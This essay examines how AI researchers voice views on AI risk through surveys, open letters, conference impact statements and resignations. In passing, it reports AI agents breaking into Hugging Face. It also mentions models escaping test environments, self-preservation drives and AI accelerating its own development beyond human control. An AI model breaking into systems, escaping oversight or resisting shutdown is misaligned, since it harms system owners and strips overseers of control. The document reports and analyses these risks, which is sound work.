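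Researchers who consider the fear of AI baseless have a good reason to say so once officials and donors act on that fear. The existence of a debate doesn't prove that its subject is worth debating, and most astronomers ignore astrology even though people spend money on it. But astronomers would have a similar reason to speak up if governments began to set policy by horoscope.

The premise is even easier to accept in 2026, when governments and newspapers discuss the subject constantly. But all this discussion also makes each additional statement less valuable. In 2015 a doctoral student could add something new just by explaining what he thought, but now he would need a fact or an argument that others had missed.

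### Why he asked for both, and why he expected good

Steinhardt asked whether AI needs as much engineering care as a bridge, and whether highly capable AI needs more than that. A researcher can answer yes to one question and no to the other, so readers who see only one answer have to guess the other and may well guess wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* gives Andrew Ng as an example. It says that he cares about AI safety but gives priority to short-term problems because he expects very capable AI to take longer, and that people who know only his remark about Mars may think he doesn't care. It adds that two people who know each other's views only from press quotes will probably overestimate how much they disagree.

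Starting with present failures also gives sceptical readers claims they can check. Steinhardt thought other researchers would hardly dispute the defects he listed in the systems of 2015. A researcher who spoke only about superintelligence would have lost that common ground and invited the complaint, which Baum quotes from Kate Crawford of Microsoft, that the subject distracts from AI's real problems.

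Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who later worked with Steinhardt, is a more recent example of someone who discusses both. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, he places the dangers along a spectrum of how capable the models are. Mass unemployment would require models quite a bit better than those he was writing about. With much better ones, a single person might be able to make a biological weapon, or AI might use energy that people need to produce food. The spectrum lets readers see how much models would have to improve before each danger became realistic. It works well for risks that grow with capability, but the Dutch benefits scandal has no obvious place on it.

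Steinhardt also wrote that he did not want to be alarmist and that AI was likely to be "net-positive for humanity". A year later, Olah called AI "overwhelmingly useful and beneficial" while announcing a paper about accidents. A person can expect a technology to do more good than harm and still fear a disaster, so these remarks need not be read as politeness.

Many researchers seem to think both that their field will do good overall and that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Among those who took a side, 87% expected future NLP research to have a positive effect on the world overall, and 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out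 nuclear war. If the same people answered both questions, at least 23% must have agreed with both statements, because the two figures add up to 123%.

### Do researchers already know what their colleagues think?

Researchers would have less to gain from stating their views if they already knew what their colleagues thought. Michael and his team tested whether they did by asking survey respondents whether they agreed with each statement, then having them predict the share of colleagues who would agree. Respondents chose from five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, so its results are dated.

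Respondents predicted, on average, that 56% of their colleagues would agree that understanding AGI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority, and 58% did. They predicted 37% agreement on the question about a nuclear-scale catastrophe, and the actual figure was 36%. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers knew AGI was controversial.

But this accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Nearly all the average predictions in the survey fell between about 35% and 73%, as expected when many people guess and their errors partly cancel out. A respondent who knew nothing would have been right about AGI by choosing the middle band, 40–60%.

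Respondents often misjudged their colleagues' views when opinion was lopsided. They expected 47% of their colleagues to believe that bigger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Michael and colleagues note that researchers learn about one another largely through invited talks, panels and social media, where prominent and controversial people get more attention. Their survey has a similar weakness, since 37% of respondents had heard about it on Twitter, and the 327 people whose answers they analysed were about 5% of those eligible.

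The premise holds for some opinions but not for others. Researchers can now use later surveys, such as those by AI Impacts, to look up roughly how worried their field is, but they can't learn the reasons from a total. The 58% who wanted to make AGI a priority may have been afraid of it, hopeful about it or curious. Steinhardt wanted researchers to explain which dangers they considered likely and why, and a survey with four boxes to tick is a poor way to do that.

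### Are the people who build AI experts on its effects?

Machine learning researchers know things that are important to this debate. For example, a politician might suggest that companies should prove mathematically that an AI system is safe before they sell it. In August 2015, Jacob Steinhardt explained to a grant-maker why this would be difficult, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt* (2015). Computer scientists could prove only simple, low-level facts about a program, such as that a number would stay within a certain range. They lacked the tools to state a complicated requirement about the real world, let alone prove that a program met it. Attackers could sometimes get round even the simple proofs by exploiting something the proof had left out. The politician needs to know this, and few philosophers or entrepreneurs could have explained it.

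Knowing how a system works is different from knowing how it will affect society. A car engineer can explain why brakes fail but has no special insight into how cars change cities. Steinhardt's record fits this pattern. Of the five dangers he predicted, cyberattacks are the closest to computer science and have developed furthest. He was least accurate about unemployment, which economists study. Five predictions by one person can't prove much, but Steinhardt also recommended that AI researchers do some of this work with economists, policy experts and security experts.

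Many researchers recognise these limits. In the 2022 survey, only 25% agreed that better data and more accurate models could in principle solve the main ethical problems of machine learning, about half as many as their colleagues predicted. 82% wanted the field to make more use of subjects such as sociolinguistics and cognitive science.

Some researchers also know little about the arguments for catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with at least a year of professional experience or graduate training in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. (P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) He asked how well they knew certain ideas from safety research and from ordinary machine learning. The table shows the share who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of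 it.

| Concept | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to want the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
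| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data | 43% |
| Markov random field | A way to describe how many uncertain quantities depend on one another | 41% |

Nearly two-thirds of these experts knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence", an idea central to Bostrom's argument. Some may have known the idea without the term, since about half agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means.

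Field found that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. His evidence is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, which would produce the same correlation. Safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried, made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

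He also ran an experiment that tests the suggestion more directly. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy (a computer scientist) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (a former OpenAI employee). The fourth, a news article about preventing misuse of AI, didn't mention extinction. Afterwards people were slightly more worried, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes' reading may be too little to change a professional opinion. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that good arguments will quickly win people over.

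The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the rest. Field connects this to a distinction Steinhardt drew in 2022 between two ways of thinking about AI safety. Engineers start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while philosophers start from very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that sound implausible today. Each group can miss something the other would notice, so both have a reason to explain their views in public.

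In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. Some written answers showed how much respondents' concerns differed. One person thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another complained that people pictured a rogue AI and ignored slow damage to society, such as growing inequality. Even one sentence like this is more useful to a donor or an official than another "agree" response.

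### Is it too early?

Steinhardt expected readers to object that researchers should wait until AI had advanced further, which he called "quite reasonable in the abstract". If the technology is going to change completely before it becomes dangerous, work on today's version may be useless. He replied that researchers already understood at least some of the risks, that some of these would arrive in the medium term, and that much of the research would also make existing systems more usable. The last point is his best, because research that improves existing systems is useful even if the danger never comes.

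Another reason, according to the Future of Life Institute, is that some safety problems may take decades to solve. At the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, the median guess for the arrival of human-level AI was 2045, although some researchers guessed it would take hundreds of years. If the safety research took twenty years, starting in 2025 would be early enough only if human-level AI arrived no sooner than 2045, and nobody could be sure of that. If it came sooner than expected, a late start would be far worse than an early one.

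Steinhardt's reply recommended five research topics, and one of them, how AI systems could learn people's values, has since produced useful results. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who had commented on a draft of the essay, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking a person which of two short clips looked better. The robot learned from about 900 answers. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

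This research made AI more usable, as Steinhardt had predicted. It also helped turn language models into popular products, which attracted investment and may have led to more dangerous systems sooner. Steinhardt had treated usefulness as an added benefit, but it can be a drawback for someone who wants more time to prepare.

Formal verification, another of his topics, has made much less difference. He pointed out that even if software transcribed speech almost perfectly, researchers wouldn't know how to state "almost perfectly" in a form they could prove. Nobody has worked out how to state such a requirement for a chatbot either.

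Other researchers were slow to take up the discussion he wanted. Seven years after his essay, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote that AI research still had no systematic discussion of how to manage rare but severe risks, including speculative long-term ones. In a February talk, *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023) was still trying to connect the failures of current systems to those people feared in future ones.

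Steinhardt later put more emphasis on the larger change. As an assistant professor at Berkeley, he wrote in a statement for the Future of Life Institute that AI might automate and then surpass almost all human labour in the coming decades. Yet 42% of Field's respondents agreed that AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about.

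### The case for keeping quiet, and Bowman's answer

A researcher could accept these arguments and still prefer to say nothing, which can be a form of honesty. Someone who has spent ten years on speech recognition has no special knowledge of wars or elections, but a newspaper may present their guess as the view of an "AI expert".

But when modest researchers stay silent, the most confident people on each side do more of the talking, and the public comes to think that researchers are more certain and more divided than they are. A researcher can also say "I don't know", which is useful to anyone who had assumed that experts knew the answer.

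Samuel Bowman, who helped run the 2022 survey of language researchers, argued that caution can also mislead people. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), written while he was at New York University and Anthropic, he said that many of his colleagues reacted to hype about AI by understating what it could do. For example, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed in 2017 that adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage could fool the question-answering programs of the time, and later papers cited this as a weakness of current systems even though newer programs did much better on the same test.

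Bowman thought such mistakes could do harm both now and later. If researchers say a system doesn't work and the public can see that it does, the public may not listen when those researchers warn that software for sorting job applications is biased. People who underestimate AI will also be less prepared for what comes next. In *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*, another appeal from 2022, he urged colleagues to engage with the dangers of much more powerful systems.

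Bowman asked his colleagues to describe the systems of the day correctly, not to exaggerate. Hype may still have been the bigger problem in 2022, since companies had products to sell and hardly anyone made money by calling AI useless, but that didn't make outdated results accurate.

Hendrycks said in the Alignment Newsletter that he would try to win researchers over with interesting problems and make safety work prestigious, rather than rely on philosophical arguments. He thought a larger community would make safety methods cheaper and developers more willing to use them. Given how little Field's readers changed their minds, this may be the better way to recruit people. But researchers who take up a problem because it is interesting needn't say whether they believe in the danger, so this approach doesn't provide the discussion that Steinhardt wanted.

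### What does the speaker stand to gain?

Readers may also wonder about the motives of researchers who warn of danger. Steinhardt's essay ends with a call for more research of the kind he wanted to do. Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for such research, listed him as a science adviser by August 2015. He thanked Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, and Nate Soares of MIRI, among others, for comments on a draft.

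Marc Andreessen made a much broader accusation in a 2023 essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition. Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI. His bootleggers include heads of AI companies who hope regulation will keep out rivals, and people who are paid to warn about AI. He also compared fear of AI to the stories of Prometheus and Frankenstein, though he granted that fire can burn things down.

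Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so by his own test readers should be suspicious of him as well. Far more money depends on building AI than on warning about it. If readers ignored everyone with a financial interest, they would miss the views of most people who understand the most capable systems, because so many of them work for companies. However, 77% of the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 thought private firms had too much influence over their field.

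When a speaker has a financial interest, there is reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's word. Steinhardt's example of a fragile program came from a paper that Daumé and Marcu had published nine years earlier, and anyone could look it up. It is much harder to check a company's claim about a model that only its own staff can use.

Companies that warn about their own products can also be suspected of marketing them, because a system that sounds dangerously powerful sounds worth buying. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. We would expect this whether the company had exaggerated the danger or had been sensibly careful about something it didn't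 yet understand.

Steinhardt asks researchers to discuss both short-term and long-term risks, and a statement that covers both is harder to dismiss as advertising. A company can impress customers by saying that its next model may be too powerful to control, but it is unlikely to impress them by admitting that its current one invents facts and misunderstands people with certain accents. A company could still list a few minor failures for effect.

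### Where evidence ends and advocacy begins

Even a sincere researcher with nothing to gain can claim too much. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in how people use them. A science arbiter answers factual questions from people making a decision. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy. An honest broker sets out a range of policies and explains what each would probably do.

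Pielke accepts that scientists may be advocates if they are open about it, but he objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which they claim to be reporting the science while steering people towards one choice. AI researchers can do this without noticing. Suppose one of them says that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, so companies must stop developing it. The percentage is a guess, and the conclusion also depends on an unstated judgment about how much risk people should accept in return for new medicines or cheaper goods. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone better qualified to make that judgment than a nurse or a bus driver.

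By this standard, Steinhardt did fairly well. He said his view that highly capable AI needs extra precautions was tentative, and he gave no probability of disaster. Each danger seemed unlikely to him on its own, but he thought finding several plausible ones was a reason to look for a common cause. He did advocate spending more on one kind of research, but he did so openly.

Few people know enough about all the subjects involved to act alone as an honest broker on AI. Pielke thought that groups with a mix of expertise were often better suited to the role. A panel on open model weights, for example, might include security researchers, doctors and lawyers, and compare full publication with restricted access. The panel would still need individual researchers to tell it what they know. One might explain how cheaply users can remove a model's safeguards, and admit to not knowing how many people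 would try.

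## How researchers have spoken: letters, required statements and warnings from employees

Few researchers have written essays like Steinhardt's, but thousands have signed letters that somebody else drafted. Signing takes a minute, and enough signatures will get a subject into the newspapers. But readers can't tell which parts of the text a signer agreed with. The table compares four letters written after the mild 2015 letter, along with a research paper with similar requests.

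| Statement | Who spoke | Risk | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Researchers, executives and members of the public | Propaganda and lost jobs, as well as loss of control | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI scientists, heads of AI companies and other public figures | Human extinction | Make reducing the risk a global priority |
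| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities | AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | Prohibit its development until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | AI research that AI speeds up beyond human control | US support for tools that could slow it down |
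| Paper on an intelligence explosion, September 2026 | 22 researchers from universities, companies and institutes | The same, and the loss of checks on power | More reporting by companies, and preparation by governments |

### The call for a pause

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the companies did not agree quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts, while other AI research could continue.

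The letter covered both short-term and long-term risks. It asked whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and take over even fulfilling jobs, and whether we should risk losing control of civilisation. Its proposals included watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes.

No leading company agreed to the pause, and hardly any of the early signers had expected one to. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of them, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Another signer had not read all of it. Most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of it described. They signed because they thought AI was moving too fast and hoped to give companies an excuse for caution, push regulators to act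 or get the public's attention. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, and people who agree to be interviewed may have more reservations than those who simply sign. But even a few cases like Vardi's show that a signature is poor evidence of what someone believes.

The number of signatures is uncertain too. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 within two months. The institute's page shows 31,810, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put the total after a year at more than 30,000. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), somebody shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added false names. The institute then improved its checks on the names at the top of the list.

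Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a paper on the dangers of large language models, which they called "stochastic parrots" because the models string likely words together without regard to meaning. They replied to the letter on 31 March 2023 through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing, including the exploitation of workers, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

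The letter mentions propaganda and objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", so "none" is too strong. But it offers nothing to an artist whose work a company has used without permission, or to a worker traumatised by filtering a model's output. A pause in training new models would also have left GPT-4 on sale, and any harm it was doing would have continued. The four critics wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and to hold them accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected, such as migrants and gig workers, to have a say.

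Mitchell raised a more practical problem in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Until someone says how to measure a model's power, companies can't comply with a limit and nobody can check whether they have.

### Twenty-two words about extinction

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs, published a much shorter statement. Its signers asked for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so it avoided the problem of false names.

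Hendrycks told Fortune that he kept the statement short because a longer one can bury its main point and "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). Altman, for example, had complained that the pause letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but he signed this statement, which had no technical detail at all, because it no longer asked for a pause. Meyer suspected that company leaders also liked a text that made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do.

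The statement was also meant to make AI's most severe risks easier to discuss. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the center said that it can be difficult to voice concerns about these risks. The names mattered more than the wording for this purpose, because a researcher who feared ridicule for mentioning extinction could now point to Hinton and Bengio.

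But the statement gives no probability, date or cause, and proposes no policy. Readers could easily assume that the signers agreed to more than they did. The press release's headline put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", while the statement only lists both as priorities. The statement also leaves out present harms. The press release says these must be addressed, but far fewer people will have read it than the statement.

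A survey at Harvard shows that agreeing with the statement reveals little about a person's other views on AI risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned people who came to hear Nate Soares talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, 93% agreed with the statement beforehand, but 43% put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment below 40%, so at least 36% did both. This audience was unusually worried. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same wording, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. None of these people had to say how much money or economic growth they would give up for the priority.

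Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at the statement very carefully. That November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm from AI. ChatGPT's popularity and Hinton's warnings had also drawn attention to the subject, so it's impossible to say how much the 22-word statement contributed.

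### A prohibition with conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger request in a text nearly as short. The signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely and controllably. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signers on the first day, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The total passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and a later copy of the Future of Life Institute website shows 134,015.

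Hinton and Bengio signed again, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. In 2023 those three had agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority, but this required nothing in particular of them. A ban would have stopped their companies from building what they were trying to build. They may still have been sincere in 2023, because someone can fear a technology and also believe that a ban would fail or give the lead to a less careful rival.

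The statement doesn't say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or what share of the public would have to approve. Russell denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He has a point, since regulators also keep a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. But drug regulators have agreed methods for testing safety, and nobody has such a method for superintelligence, so the proposal would work as a ban until someone invents one.

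The institute published a poll at the same time. In its account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), its president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll found that only 5% supported the current unregulated development, but the other 95% would include anyone who wanted better labels on chatbots, whatever they thought about superintelligence. The relevant figure for the statement is the 64% who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

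By October 2026 no major government had adopted the prohibition.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Only employees of AI companies signed the next letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They said there was a real risk that AI would speed up its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control the result. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow such work deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

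This wording let people who disagreed about a slowdown sign the same letter. Zvi Mowshowitz collected comments from signers in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to a galaxy full of artificial superintelligences. Both thought the world should have the option of slowing down.

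Soares, who runs MIRI, criticised the letter for playing down the danger. He suspected that the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while many of the signers meant machines that might replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was the right choice, because a blunter text would have had fewer and less prominent signers. That may be true for a campaign, but the ambiguity keeps readers from learning what the people building AI expect.

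A programmer's copy of the first day's list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Only 70 left a comment. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed by the first evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Many employees may not have seen the letter by then, so we can't infer that those who hadn't signed disagreed. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic, so the fear isn't limited to junior employees.

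According to experts cited by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, powerful executives would ask a government for help to slow down because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a problem in game theory in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. The argument is sound but limited, and companies can also use it to excuse risks they could have avoided on their own. For example, OpenAI let warning signs pass in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, although no rival forced it to.

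Within days, Axios quoted Altman as saying that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. In September, Amodei published an essay on how to do it.

Researchers and employees also wrote letters about more immediate risks in 2026. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter opposing US military pressure on AI companies to give up some of their ethical limits. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying that the pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They saw signing as useful in itself because it told employees at each company what their counterparts thought. In July more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives urged governments to prepare for economic change that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to CMS's *'We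 Must Act Now'* (2026). Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu, usually sceptical about AI's effect on productivity, thought it likely that AI would displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

### A paper that shows its reasoning

In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) defended the fear behind "Pacing the Frontier" more fully in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They ask what would happen if AI took over the research and development (R&D) that produces better AI. The 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists it as a working paper from two research groups, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy.

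The process they describe is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. Whether it speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues express this with a number, *r*, which is roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the effort makes the software more than twice as efficient, so a company can run more than twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling of effort then takes less time, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, each round brings a smaller gain than the last, and progress slows.

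Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster than in 2026 within about a year and a half.

Other limits may well prevent an explosion. Researchers need expensive chips to test new ideas. If those tests have to grow in step with the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software alone couldn't cause an explosion, but Chan and colleagues don't know whether they do. Large models can also take three months or more to train, however clever the researchers are, and nobody has good data on which parts of the work will resist automation. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and say that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion.

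This is much closer to what Steinhardt wanted than any of the letters are. A sceptic can explain what is wrong with the estimate of *r* or the assumption about chips. The abstract's claim that AI is "on track" to automate most AI research within a few years is worded less carefully than the body, because the evidence comes from extending recent trends and from figures that AI companies report about themselves.

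The paper's requests follow from the gaps in its evidence. Companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving and what incidents occur internally. Governments would develop ways to constrain an explosion before one began, because passing laws afterwards would take too long. The companies hold much of the missing data, and three of the paper's authors work for OpenAI or Anthropic, so they may know more than they were free to publish.

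### Asking every author

Signing a letter is voluntary, but in 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a section on the work's broader impact, meaning its possible good and bad effects on society. Researchers whose work was theoretical could write that the section did not apply. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of what this section contained.

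Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read 300 of the statements. Researchers had discussed effects on privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, among other things, but their statements varied greatly in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues gathered the statements from all the accepted papers and looked at how willing researchers were to discuss harms as well as benefits. An author who wanted a paper accepted had little reason to describe a danger in detail. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that a conference needs to give authors better incentives and clearer guidance, and be more open about how it judges the results.

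The requirement suits risks from specific applications better than risks from general improvements. Someone who builds a face-recognition system can say who might misuse it, but someone who makes neural networks train 3% faster contributes a little to everything those networks do, including any catastrophe, and can say little that is useful about that in a paragraph. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a separate form for authors to explain how their work might raise or lower existential risk. Few authors outside their circle have used it.

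NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. Since 2021 authors have filled in a checklist instead, and they may discuss social effects anywhere in the paper. In the 2025 version, they state whether the paper covers both positive and negative effects on society by answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and add a short justification. "No" is acceptable with a good reason, but the organisers reject papers submitted without the checklist.

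Another leading conference, ICML, made impact statements compulsory in 2024 and supplied a standard text for authors with nothing particular to add. It says the work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This saves time for people who have nothing to say, but it also lets those who haven't thought about the question give the same answer as those who have, so requiring a statement doesn't ensure that researchers are candid.

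### Leaving in order to speak

Employees of AI companies often know things that outsiders can't find out, and have more to lose by saying them. Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he thought had acted responsibly. Meyer notes that Hinton had avoided criticising any company while he worked at Google. Loyalty was apparently enough to restrain one of the field's most famous scientists. He was 75 and could easily afford to leave, unlike most of his younger colleagues.

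Contracts can silence people more directly. A confidentiality agreement forbids employees to reveal company secrets, which is reasonable for a product design but not for evidence that the product is dangerous. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals no secrets. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign, although he believed it would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares away and released former employees from the agreement.

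Kokotajlo was among 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic who published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" that June. Six of them remained anonymous, according to The Hill. Their list of risks included deeper inequality, misinformation and a loss of control that might end in extinction. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, to provide an anonymous way to report concerns and to allow open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They argued that existing laws mostly protected people who reported crimes, and that many dangerous things a company might do with AI were legal.

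Anonymity has remained common. On the first day of "Pacing the Frontier", 267 of the 1,134 signers withheld their names, even though the letter was mild and was endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic, which employed the two largest groups of signers. Some may just have wanted to avoid publicity, but many more would presumably hesitate to criticise their own company.

Owning shares in their company can make employees less candid or more so. Shares give them a reason to want the company to succeed and to believe that its success is good for the world. Shares usually vest gradually, so employees who leave early give some up. Once employees can sell their vested shares, it is easier for them to leave. Guggenheim mentions that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees would soon be worth tens of millions of dollars or more, and that some were looking for causes to give it to. Such people have little financial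 reason to keep quiet, unless their wealth is still in shares they can't sell, which would lose value if their warnings frightened investors.

Two researchers resigned publicly in February 2026 for different reasons. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the *New York Times* that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertisers could use this information to manipulate them. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave few details. Readers could judge Hitzig's argument because the advertisements were public, but they couldn't tell whether Sharma had seen something alarming that he could not describe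 or was expressing a more general unease.

In September Jacob Coxon, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier, left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that month that he had left before his shares vested. The money he gave up is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. Chivers reports that Paul Christiano supported the warning and said that most people could die. In the same announcement, Christiano said he was joining the safety team at OpenAI's non-profit to reduce the danger. The two men had similar fears but made opposite decisions about where to work, so a resignation is weaker evidence of how large a researcher thinks the risk is than of whether they think they can reduce it from inside.

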